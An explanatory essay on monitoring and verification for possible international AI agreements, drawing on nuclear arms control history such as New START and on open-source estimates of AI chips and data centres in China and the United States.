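# Monitoring and Verification in International AI Agreements

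## What monitoring and verification each try to find out

Governments use monitoring to find out what another state is doing, and verification to find out whether it is keeping its promises. People confuse the two partly because governments use much the same satellites, records and inspectors for both. Most of the practice comes from arms control, and in the last few years researchers have been working out how it might apply to artificial intelligence.

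Monitoring and verification both exist because governments cannot see what their rivals do with AI. The work happens on chips inside closed buildings, and an analysis in Lawfare observes that competition limits how much states and companies will reveal. Governments therefore rely on rough guesses. Tao (2025), *China's AI compute centers*, compares two outside estimates of the American lead in AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, gave the United States about 70 percent of the world total and China roughly 15 percent, a lead of about five to one. RAND, a think tank, put the American advantage in high-performance clusters at up to ten to one. The two estimates measure slightly different things, but a policymaker could reasonably come away with either number. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the US government secretly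 keeps a credible estimate, and offers its own in case it does not.

### A large data centre abroad

A data centre in Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, houses AI chips that belong to the Chinese company Huawei. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in a public directory of such sites, puts its size in August 2026 at 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment and about 81,000 "H100-equivalents", the number of H100 chips from the American firm Nvidia that would match the site's performance. Epoch AI didn't need a treaty to make this estimate. It relied heavily on satellite photographs of the buildings and their cooling equipment, and also used company disclosures and what it knew about the supply of chips.

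A foreign government monitors the site to learn how big it is, how fast it is growing and what kind of AI system it could produce. The answers matter to that government whether or not China has agreed to anything. Suppose China and the United States had agreed to limit the amount of calculation either could use for training, which is the long computation that produces an AI model. The government would then also want verification, which means finding out whether the site had stayed under the limit for each model.

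Monitoring gathers information about an activity, and that information is useful whether or not anyone has made a commitment about it. Verification checks whether a party is keeping a stated commitment, and it ends in a judgement about compliance. The commitment can be a rule, a limit or a standard, set out in a treaty or a less formal agreement.

Monitoring and verification need different things from the same evidence. An estimate of a data centre's size that is a third too high still gives a defence planner a fair idea of what the other side has, but it may be useless for deciding whether the site exceeds a limit. Even an exact figure for size would not settle whether the owner is complying, because a huge data centre can spend its time on permitted work while a modest one breaks the limit by running for longer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025)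 calls it a "large leap" from locating a data centre to determining how its owner uses it.

Baker and colleagues also borrow two terms from computer security that recur throughout the field. The prover is the party trying to show that it complies, and the verifier is the party checking. A prover normally begins with a declaration, a statement of what it has and what it does. The verifier must then establish that the declared activity complies with the rules and that there is no undeclared activity, meaning activity the prover was required to declare but did not. An unannounced data centre that outsiders have not yet found counts as undeclared activity only if the prover had a duty to declare it under a commitment.

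### Purpose and access

Much of the confusion in the literature comes from conflating two distinctions. The first is purpose, or whether the information is collected to check whether a state is keeping a commitment. The second is access, or whether the observed state has to consent. Satellites and espionage are unilateral because they need no consent, and arms control treaties call the accepted unilateral methods "national technical means". Inspections, data exchanges and installed sensors are cooperative because the observed state has to allow them. Either kind of access can serve either purpose, so there are four combinations.

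| | No consent needed (unilateral means) | Consent needed (cooperative measures) |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment to check (monitoring) | Satellite images of a foreign data centre, with no treaty | Voluntary data sharing, with no limit attached |
| A commitment to check (verification) | Satellite images that help to check a treaty | On-site inspections under a treaty |

The Hohhot estimate belongs in the top left. Using satellites to support a treaty has a long-standing nuclear precedent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to evaluate what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan its inspections. Sometimes a treaty needs only unilateral means. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) gives the example of the naval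 agreements of the early twentieth century, which had no inspection system because governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval build-up.

Most people picture inspection under a treaty when they hear the word verification. For AI, *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes international inspectors who would visit data centres to count the chips, examine them for tampering and set up cameras. Its model is START, the treaty on American and Russian nuclear forces.

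Voluntary sharing with no limit attached is the least familiar combination, though companies already do a version of it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* mentions that the data centre developer Crusoe published the power capacity and number of chips at Stargate Abilene, a Texas site associated with OpenAI and Oracle. Crusoe was not showing that it obeyed a limit. The equivalent between governments would be to exchange chip counts every year without either side accepting a limit.

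Monitoring information is "meaningful without cooperation" in the sense that it is useful even without an agreement, though collecting it may involve cooperation. Crusoe cooperated fully in making its figures public, and a foreign analyst would want them even if no AI agreement existed. Other findings lose their value without the commitment they were meant to check. Harack and colleagues describe a jointly secured facility that would test a prover's confidential data against agreed rules and release only the result. A result of "compliant" is useful to someone who cares about those rules, but anyone else would learn almost nothing from it about what the prover is doing.

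Real proposals often mix the combinations. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, proposes an organisation whose first layer would be a "Global AI Monitoring Network" drawing on power-grid data, semiconductor export data and voluntary telemetry (readings that operators choose to send in). The second layer is on-site inspections, which an anomaly in the first layer can trigger. Grid and export data would be useful even without a treaty, so "monitoring" is a fair name for the network. But when inspectors use an anomaly to decide where to look for a breach, the same data serves verification. Treaties can also make unilateral means work better. Wasil and colleagues suggest that parties could promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, as in START.

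Authors use these terms differently. Harack and colleagues call satellite observation and intelligence work "unilateral verification", and say that it typically presumes no agreement, formal or tacit, that would make the checking easier. A footnote adds that their "verification" includes activities that others call reporting or monitoring. Where there is no commitment to check, these activities are monitoring in the sense above. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification more broadly, as the ability of one party to attest to what another does, and does not mention a promise. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a case study of lessons for AI, treats monitoring and verification as a unit, "M&V". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is much closer to the narrow definition, since it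 ties verification to rules that the parties have agreed. Usage also varies outside AI. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft notes that popular usage lets "verification" cover both functions, although arms control specialists separate gathering data from judging compliance.

Harack and colleagues think unilateral means can reveal the broad shape of a state's investment in computing and power, and can help to catch false or incomplete declarations, but are of limited use for learning which computations a rival is running. The term "unilateral verification" may lead readers to conclude that a state could use satellites to police a limit on training, which is much more than Harack and colleagues claim.

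### Compute: flow, stock and use

Most proposals for monitoring or verification focus on compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI systems and the calculations those chips perform. In a training run, a developer passes large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Training the most advanced models usually occupies thousands of chips for months.

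The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Wasil and colleagues put the largest runs of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reported that the compute used to train frontier models had roughly doubled every six months for a decade, so that figure will date quickly. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a developer must declare a training run, obtain a licence for it or refrain from it.

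FLOP measures the total number of operations performed, while a chip's speed is the number it performs per second. A thousand chips running for a hundred days perform as many operations as ten thousand of the same chips running for ten days, if both groups are equally efficient. An observer who knows only how many chips a building holds therefore cannot tell whether anyone in it has crossed a FLOP threshold.

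So it helps to separate the flow of chips, the stock of chips and how people use them. Flow is the movement of chips from factory to buyer to data centre. One source is customs records, which could show, in an example from Wasil and colleagues, a sudden surge in imports to a region far beyond what its declared facilities need. Another source is sales figures. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI had calculated from the sales of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Exact sales numbers are often unavailable, so the total relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates. It also doesn't show which buildings the chips ended up in.

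Stock is the compute installed at known sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* attributed about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15 percent of the world total, to 13 large American sites. Epoch AI has since extended its directory and now estimates that it covers 46 percent of the AI compute deployed worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily secret, since some data centres are too obscure to make the news and many smaller ones could together hold a lot of chips. Still, the width of that interval gives some idea of how much a capable team can establish from open sources.

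Use is the hardest of the three to observe from outside. Even with a perfect analysis of a building, Epoch AI sometimes cannot tell which company is using it, because rental deals are often confidential. A developer can also spread one training run over several data centres, as Google has done with its Gemini models. Harack and colleagues conclude that a verifier would have to work out whether computations at different places and times belong to the same model.

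What a state promises therefore affects how hard the promise is to check. Wasil and colleagues consider two kinds of violation, an unauthorised data centre and an unauthorised training run. A cap on a data centre's capacity limits the stock of computing hardware, which outsiders can partly check with photographs and power data. They can check much less of a FLOP threshold from outside, because it limits how the hardware is used.

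Monitoring and verification focus on compute because the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and leave little trace. Chips are physical objects, and advanced AI needs so many of them that the buildings and their power supplies are hard to miss. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* rates training compute as "moderately transparent" on these grounds. Chips can also be counted and their performance measured, and few firms make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, so tracking them would require relatively few players to agree. The Board adds that states could link verification to enforcement because they can withhold chips from one another. It concedes that this makes compute contested, since some countries already enforce export controls on it.

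Compute is an imperfect measure of what AI systems can do, which is what worries governments. As algorithms improve, the same number of operations can produce a more capable model, so a threshold that caught every worrying model one year may miss some the next. Harack and colleagues plan for rapid progress of this kind. They also note that the most powerful consumer graphics cards come close to specialised AI chips in performance, and that people can run or modify an openly released model on ordinary hardware at little cost. Baker and colleagues accept the limitation and consider only activities that use thousands of high-end chips over several months, partly because checking much smaller ones could mean intruding on consumer hardware.

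## How arms control separates collecting from judging

Arms control specialists separated collecting information from judging it long before anyone proposed counting AI chips. Ifft defines monitoring as gathering data relevant to an obligation in an agreement, so photographing a rival's missile bases when no treaty is in place does not count. He places the judgement about compliance at the political level, so the people who collect the evidence usually do not decide whether it shows a breach.

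### One warhead limit in five steps

The US Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* divides a verification regime into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. New START, the American-Russian treaty that entered into force in February 2011, is a good example of all five. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, and the two governments later had a dispute over that number.

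A treaty's text defines what counts toward its limits. A long-range missile can carry several warheads, each inside a reentry vehicle, the shell that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. New START counted the reentry vehicles mounted on deployed missiles. It counted each heavy bomber as one warhead because neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, although the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* gives a bomber's maximum load as 16 to 20. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites an outside estimate that Russia had around 1,718 deployed warheads in 2025. That is well over the treaty's limit of 1,550, but it doesn't establish a breach, because an outside estimate may not count bombers as the treaty did.

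The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no such language. The United States and Russia promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on 31 December 2012, but they never agreed on what a deployed warhead was, and each side declared the number it wanted to count. Neither could break the limit before that date because it did not yet apply. For most of those years both governments were still collecting detailed information under START, the 1991 treaty that New START later replaced. The Congressional Research Service concludes that they could not have verified the Moscow Treaty even with this information.

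For monitoring, both sides relied mainly on satellites and other unilateral means, and New START added several cooperative measures. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) lists those relevant to the warhead limit. Twice a year, each side declared its warhead total and the number of warheads on missiles at each base. It also notified the other side when missiles moved or changed status. Inspectors could visit a base at short notice up to ten times a year. The host had to declare the number of reentry vehicles on each deployed missile there, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted its reentry vehicles themselves. The host could cover the reentry vehicles to protect other information, but had to cover each one separately so that inspectors could still count them.

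Analysts then combined these sources into a picture of the whole force. When a missile went into storage, or a crew unloaded a submarine before a long overhaul, the warheads left the deployed total. American analysts could use the notifications to estimate how the Russian total changed between declarations. Some uncertainty always remains, and the Congressional Research Service points out that new data can increase it if they conflict with the old.

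Evaluation is the step at which a government decides whether the other side has complied. By 2024 Russia had stopped the declarations, notifications and inspections. The State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale that year, but thought Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might at times have exceeded it by a small number. It therefore reported that it was "unable to make a determination" that Russia had remained in compliance, although its assessment was good enough for defence planning.

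Resolution covers what a government does about a suspected violation. It can raise the matter through diplomats or a treaty commission, adjust its own forces or, in the extreme case, leave the treaty. New START had a commission that was supposed to meet at least twice a year, but Russia refused to convene it. The United States withheld its own data and notifications in response. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it intended to keep to the limits but declined to discuss American concerns. The State Department called the warhead question a serious compliance concern but found that Russia's noncompliance did not threaten US national security. Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control*, called for a much tougher response, arguing that the United States would do better to help defeat Russia in Ukraine than to act as if sustaining a failed agreement were the priority.

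### What governments would collect anyway

The Congressional Research Service observes that the United States and Russia would run their satellites, radars and electronic surveillance even if they had no treaty to verify, because these systems supply basic intelligence. But each country's inspectors entered the other's bases only because a treaty let them in. This distinction also applies well to other technologies.

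It also observes that the information a government needs for verification may be more "discrete and specific" than what it wants for intelligence. For example, START limited the throw-weight of each side's missiles, which is roughly the weight they can carry on their front end. Telemetry, the readings a missile broadcasts during a test flight, helped the United States check that limit. It also showed how many times a missile released a mock warhead, which helped in deciding how many warheads to count for each type of missile. New START had no throw-weight limit and counted the warheads actually on each missile, and Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, said that the United States did not need telemetry to verify it. The two sides still agreed to exchange telemetry for up to five launches a year, to keep some openness about their forces rather than to check compliance.

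The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, is an even clearer example. It prohibits nuclear explosions but not preparations for them. Ifft explains that the negotiators discussed this explicitly, and that the United States held that a state might prepare in order to be ready if it ever had to withdraw from the treaty. Even clear evidence of preparations does not entitle another party to request an inspection. An intelligence service would want to know everything about a rival's preparations at a test site, but under the treaty there would be no violation to judge until a device exploded.

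A narrow requirement can still be hard to meet. The State Department wanted a single number from Russia, the count of deployed warheads, but reported that its unilateral means alone could not supply all the information it needed.

### Who makes the judgement

Arms control institutions separate collection from judgement fairly deliberately. Ifft explains that inspectors may identify an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This limit makes their visits less confrontational. It also reflects how little an inspector knows, since a judgement may need evidence from many sources beyond what one team saw at one base on one day.

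Under the main American-Russian treaties, each government judged the other's compliance and could raise complaints in a joint commission that met in secret and could discuss classified material. The State Department reports to Congress on compliance every year and sometimes accuses another country of a "violation". International organisations generally prefer the milder word "noncompliance".

The test-ban treaty spreads the judgement more widely. Its International Monitoring System was designed to have 337 facilities around the world, with sensors that detect tremors, radioactive material, and sound waves in the oceans and the air. The system shares its data with the member states. Some of them, including the United States, can process all the raw data themselves. A data centre in Vienna supplies the others with finished products and, on request, expert technical analysis, which is free within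 reason. A state that suspects a test can request an on-site inspection based on the network's data or on technical information it has gathered itself.

In principle, every member then decides for itself whether another has complied, a point the United States has stressed. Ifft doubts that every state can do this, and asks how Bolivia, for instance, could reach an informed view on the technical details of activities alleged in Iran. Many small states therefore rely on an executive council or a similar body to draw conclusions for them. Collecting and judging are then less separate than they are under the formal rules, because the staff who analyse the data for a small state also do much to shape its opinion.

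Ifft thinks international bodies are well qualified to judge, and that after the failure to find banned weapons in Iraq, most of the world trusts them more than it trusts any single country. But intelligence services hold back information from them to protect sources, which is a serious handicap. As a compromise, Ifft suggests that governments point inspectors towards suspicious sites without revealing how they learned of them. The inspectors would have to take such tips partly on trust, but over time they would find out whose tips were reliable.

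### Why the judgement is political

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors, and every visit was also an opportunity to spy. War on the Rocks stresses that no technical expert had produced either number. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about other things, including inspection procedures, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection. Better seismometers would have reduced the uncertainty, but the two governments would still have had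 to decide how much to accept.

In the 1970s, American officials tried to define a general standard for verification. They called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. Reagan administration officials thought this too lax. They believed that the Soviet Union might break rules even where it gained no military advantage, and that ignoring such violations would hurt the United States politically. Their standard of "effective verification" therefore also covered lesser violations that might call for a political response.

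In practice the two standards were much the same, at least when officials were asking the Senate to approve a treaty. Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser, testified in 1988 that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave him "high confidence, not perfect confidence". He was confident that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for any length of time without the United States getting some sign of it. That assurance depends on what counts as "militarily meaningful", which no sensor can measure.

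How much checking a government demands also depends on how much it expects the other side to cheat. During the Cold War some Americans imagined elaborate schemes for hiding missiles, and negotiators designed inspections to expose such schemes. By 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, saw no need for detailed verification in the Moscow Treaty, because neither side had an interest in evading reductions it already planned to make. Many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s opposed treaties however good the monitoring was, arguing that detecting violations would be pointless if the United States lacked the will or the forces to respond.

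Inspectors can prove a violation by finding one illegal missile, but finding none doesn't prove compliance, because they may have looked in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Ifft concludes that an international body may know enough to declare a state noncompliant but should be careful about certifying that a state complies. He adds that, taken to extremes, this principle would prevent any compliance question from being resolved. A body can often say, however, that it found no evidence for a particular accusation.

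A handful of warhead inspections puts large-scale cheating at serious risk of discovery, though it will often miss a small excess. Suppose that inspectors checked ten missiles a year, chosen at random from a large force. If one missile in ten secretly carried an extra warhead, the chance of finding at least one of them would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. If only one in a hundred did, the chance would fall to about 10 percent. Real inspectors chose a base first and then a missile, so the true odds would differ, but the general pattern would hold. The Congressional Research Service says that the inspections were meant to deter cheating, not to add up the total.

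START also relied on deterrence to deal with hidden missiles. In the 1980s the United States did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built, and worried that some would go uncounted. START therefore let American inspectors watch the plant at Votkinsk around the clock. A fence surrounded the site, and every vehicle big enough to carry a restricted missile had to leave through one gate, which had scales and other measuring devices. Each mobile missile had a serial number in a shared database, and the owner had to give notice before moving it to another base. Under these rules, a single missile in the wrong location, or with a number that was not on the list, would raise the question of a violation even if nobody knew the true total. The Congressional Research Service accepts that a determined Soviet effort could still have hidden some missiles, but doing so would have cost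 more and carried a greater risk of discovery.

### What the inspections taught beyond compliance

The formal purpose of the START inspections was only to confirm what each side already knew from its own satellites and the other's declarations. Participants reported that they also learned useful things about weapons, facilities and procedures not directly related to the treaty's limits. Regular contact eased suspicion, and years of studying telemetry helped each side better understand the other's missiles, which may have discouraged worst-case assumptions.

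American politicians valued this knowledge in its own right. In November 2009, shortly before START expired, Senator Jon Kyl warned that the United States would lose a significant source of information about Russian nuclear forces, and that Russia would lose information about American ones.

The information the two governments collected to verify START also remained useful after the treaty expired. After 15 years of counting, the United States was far less worried about hidden mobile missiles than in the late 1980s, so New START's negotiators could drop the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk. They used START's final data as the starting point for the new treaty instead of repeating the baseline inspections. The Congressional Research Service expected the old data to stay useful for as long as both countries kept the same weapons in service.

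New START continued the practice on a large scale. By February 2018, the two countries had carried out 252 on-site inspections and exchanged more than 14,700 notifications, according to the Arms Control Association. The *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, a 2012 progress report, says the data exchanges provided a "very detailed picture" of both forces, which each side could then confirm through inspections. The declarations could reveal large changes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty* records that in 2017 Russia's declared warhead count fell from 1,765 to 1,561 between consecutive published updates.

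### What was left when New START ended

New START expired on 5 February 2026, but it had been losing its cooperative measures for six years. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19, while notifications continued, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* reports. Both governments had agreed to that pause, but on 8 August 2022 Russia announced that it was suspending inspections, saying that American travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States. The State Department (2023) disputed this, saying that Russia had been free to inspect but chose not to, and that it refused an American inspection that same month.

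President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia would suspend the treaty altogether. Russia gave formal notice on 28 February and stopped sending data and notifications the same day. The United States withheld its own data from 1 March and its notifications from 1 June. Russia still promised to respect the treaty's limits, but for the three years until the treaty expired there was hardly any cooperation in checking that it did. That period is therefore a useful test of unilateral means of verification.

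Unilateral means of monitoring did better than one might expect. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the United States used only these means, without inspections, to find that Russia might briefly have exceeded the warhead limit. A government needs capable tools to suspect a small excess over 1,550 warheads without entering a base. According to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*, another State Department report, issued in January 2026, estimated that Russia had not significantly exceeded the caps.

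But those tools could not settle whether Russia had complied. The State Department concluded that inspections, declarations and notifications would have been "uniquely valuable" for judging compliance, though they would not have removed all uncertainty about the 2024 count. Washington had an interest in stressing the damage Russia's conduct had done, but the reasoning is sound, because Russia was so close to the limit that a small error in the estimate could change the answer. The three years probably also make unilateral means look more effective than they are, since American analysts were still drawing on decades of declarations and inspections. That knowledge will become less reliable as Russia replaces its missiles or changes what they carry.

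The main worry now is that both countries could add warheads to missiles they already have. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could put roughly 400 more on its land-based missiles and another 200 to 300 on its submarines. It estimates that the United States could double the number on its land-based missiles from 400 to 800, though this would take a lot of time and money. Pavel Podvig, of the UN's disarmament research institute, told NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* that "the real loss will be a loss of transparency". In the same report, Mackenzie Knight-Boyle, a researcher at the Federation, feared that each side would load hundreds of extra warheads because it believed the other was doing so. It is too early to know whether these forecasts are right.

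Little has replaced the treaty. Russia's foreign ministry declared that neither side was bound by any obligation, although Russian officials said that Russia would keep to the central limits as long as the United States did. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an August article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that the United States had turned down Russia's offer to keep the limits because Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that the two governments were not talking and that Russia saw no point in proposing anything more. American analysts can still compare what they see with Russia's conditional promise, but they have no declarations to test and no joint commission in which to raise a discrepancy.

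Some of the American procedures for judging also ended with the treaty. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the executive branch had to certify to the Senate each year that its satellites and other unilateral means were sufficient to monitor Russian compliance. It also had to report annually on how the treaty was working. The satellites, which the United States would operate in any case, remained.

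### Whether the line holds in practice

A sceptic could object that collecting and judging are not fully separate in practice, because treaty limits determine what governments collect. Telemetry sharing shrank once New START dropped the limit on throw-weight. American inspectors began to count the actual warheads on a missile because the new treaty limited actual warheads. Negotiators sometimes write a rule specifically to make inspection unnecessary. New START banned converting missile-defence silos into silos for long-range missiles, so Russian inspectors had neither the need nor the right to visit American missile-defence silos.

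A treaty changes even unilateral collection. In the 1979 SALT II agreement, the two sides agreed to build certain similar weapons with visible differences so that satellites could tell them apart. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal for "Cooperative Technical Means", under which states would use satellites and other remote sensors to check the number of missile launchers and bombers without sending inspectors. The proposal's designers would be choosing what to limit partly by what a satellite can see. A sceptic might say that if judgement shapes the evidence this thoroughly, collecting and judging are one activity, and the specialists' definitions only describe a division of labour.

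The Congressional Research Service advises readers to distinguish the intelligence value of information from its verification value, because limits and monitoring provisions depend on each other. If inspectors count the warheads at a base under a treaty, the count will still interest a military planner after the treaty ends, but whether it shows a violation depends on a limit and a counting rule. The START data kept their intelligence value when the treaty expired in 2009. In 2025, American officials could describe the Russian force with some confidence but declined to certify that it complied.

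The answer works less well for data that mean little outside the treaty, such as the serial numbers inspectors read off mobile missiles to check against the list for that base.

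## The case for monitoring without an agreement

When New START expired, the United States kept its satellites running because it wanted the images for its own purposes. Governments have similar reasons to monitor AI, even though no treaty limits how much computing power the leading states may build.

The most obvious reason to monitor without an agreement is to get early warning of what others are building. Builders began clearing land at the Hohhot site in October 2023, and Epoch AI judges from satellite images that the first AI building was running by June 2025, so anyone watching had about twenty months' notice. The site then grew from an estimated 19,000 H100-equivalents to 81,000 in fourteen months, so a government that looked only once a year could have been badly out of date.

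Governments also need the information for their own decisions. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and has debated at length whether to allow sales of Nvidia's H200. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Making or rebutting that argument requires an estimate of how many AI chips Chinese factories produce.

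Monitoring can also show what a future agreement would have to cover. ChinaTalk found that most of China's computing power comes from chips that Chinese companies make and chips abroad that they use remotely through cloud services. A treaty that counted only the chips in China would miss the ones used remotely. It would help negotiators to know this before they write the treaty's definitions.

None of this requires a rival's agreement, and some of it is cheap. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

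Another argument for starting early is that states currently have less to hide. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to do their large training runs in a few big data centres as long as nothing forbids it. Once an agreement prohibits such runs, a state that wants to cheat has a reason to spread the work across more sites. Observers who start now can learn what normal development looks like before any state has that reason. The advantage is partial, because military projects are secret anyway and export controls already give buyers a motive to disguise where their chips came from.

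### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies much more on intelligence gathering. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state far enough ahead in AI could dominate its rivals or lose control of its AI, and that the rivals would sabotage the project to prevent either. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A threatened state would begin with espionage and could move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, strikes on data centres. If every leading state understands this, the threat should deter them all from racing ahead.

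The strategy works only if rivals can see the dangerous project in time. Large data centres are hard to hide, but one of the main dangers the strategy is meant to prevent is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research so quickly that each generation soon builds a better one. From above, a data centre where that was happening could look the same as one answering customers' questions.

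Jason Ross Arnold (2025) made this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, arguing that chips and data centres are poor proxies for progress and that a state could miss a real bid for dominance or attack a project that was not one. In January 2025 a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised many Americans who had been judging Chinese progress by access to chips. David Abecassis of MIRI, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), also doubted that recursion would make a workable red line, since a state might recognise it too late to act.

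In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics by defending deterrence under imperfect observation. They are right that a government planning a deliberate gamble may hold back if it merely fears getting caught. But this does little to prevent a state from attacking because it wrongly believes its rival is racing, and without an agreement the rival has no accepted way to prove its innocence. Deterrence therefore needs much better information than export policy does, about the activity that outsiders find hardest to observe.

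### Counting chips from the factory onwards

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues listed five unilateral methods: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. They cited precedents from other fields for most of them. Researchers outside government have since applied several of these methods to AI, which makes it easier to see where errors arise.

Chip accounting starts with production. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, had poor yields, meaning that many of its chips did not work. It also gave Ascend only a small share of its capacity, because phone processors made better business sense, and it could change that share quickly. An observer who knows the size of the factory therefore still has to estimate how much of its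 capacity goes to AI chips and how many of those chips work.

Epoch AI avoids some of these problems by looking at a scarce component, the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. It projects that Huawei's output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028. This conclusion is more useful to a policymaker than an exact-looking count because it holds even if the estimate of Huawei's memory supply is wrong by that much.

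The next step is to add up a country's purchases. Using company filings and Epoch AI's sales data, ChinaTalk estimated that China legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign companies, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. This is the most reliable part of its total because the sellers are public companies. However, measuring in H100-equivalents can understate a chip's usefulness. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But the H20 has high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk says it is arguably better than the H100 at inference, which means running a finished model for users.

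The total for China, including domestic, smuggled and remotely used chips, came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A ChinaTalk colleague then estimated how much computing China's AI services and training need, and also got 2.8 million. The two authors compared results only afterwards.

The match is less reassuring than it sounds because the second estimate depends on an uncertain assumption. It found that China needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then divided by 0.2 to get about 2.8 million, assuming that only 20 percent of China's chips were working at any moment. The author considered anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which would give a total of 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent. He acknowledged that both estimates might be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

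Customs and financial records can show where chips go after the sale. Customs data record what exporters and importers declare, and analysts use them to infer where computing power is building up. They miss chips made locally and misdescribed shipments. Financial intelligence analysts use payments, such as large purchases of specialised hardware, to try to work out who is building what, but the company that pays may be a front for someone else. Governments already do similar work in other fields. Under the US Blue Lantern programme, officials check arms exports before they grant a licence, before shipment and again after delivery.

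A smuggling case in Texas shows how analysts can lose track of chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the Houston company Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using paperwork that misstated the goods and their destination. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, which an analyst working from sales records could easily have counted as American. The money was easier to follow, and prosecutors traced more than $50 million in transfers back to China.

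Prosecutions don't reliably show how many chips are smuggled. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90 percent range of about 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk's similar simulation for 2025 produced a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents, a higher figure partly because smugglers had begun to carry a newer and much faster Nvidia chip.

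### Estimating a data centre from its cooling

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which has to leave the building. Epoch AI uses this to estimate a site's power. Its analysts identify the type of cooling equipment in a satellite image, count the units and measure features such as the fans. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, tells them how much heat each unit can remove. They then calculate:

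IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To find out how many chips the site can run, the analysts divide IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power. Often they don't know which chips are inside, so they infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

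The model's estimate for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, was close to the capacity listed in a permit. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The permit listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which is about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversions.

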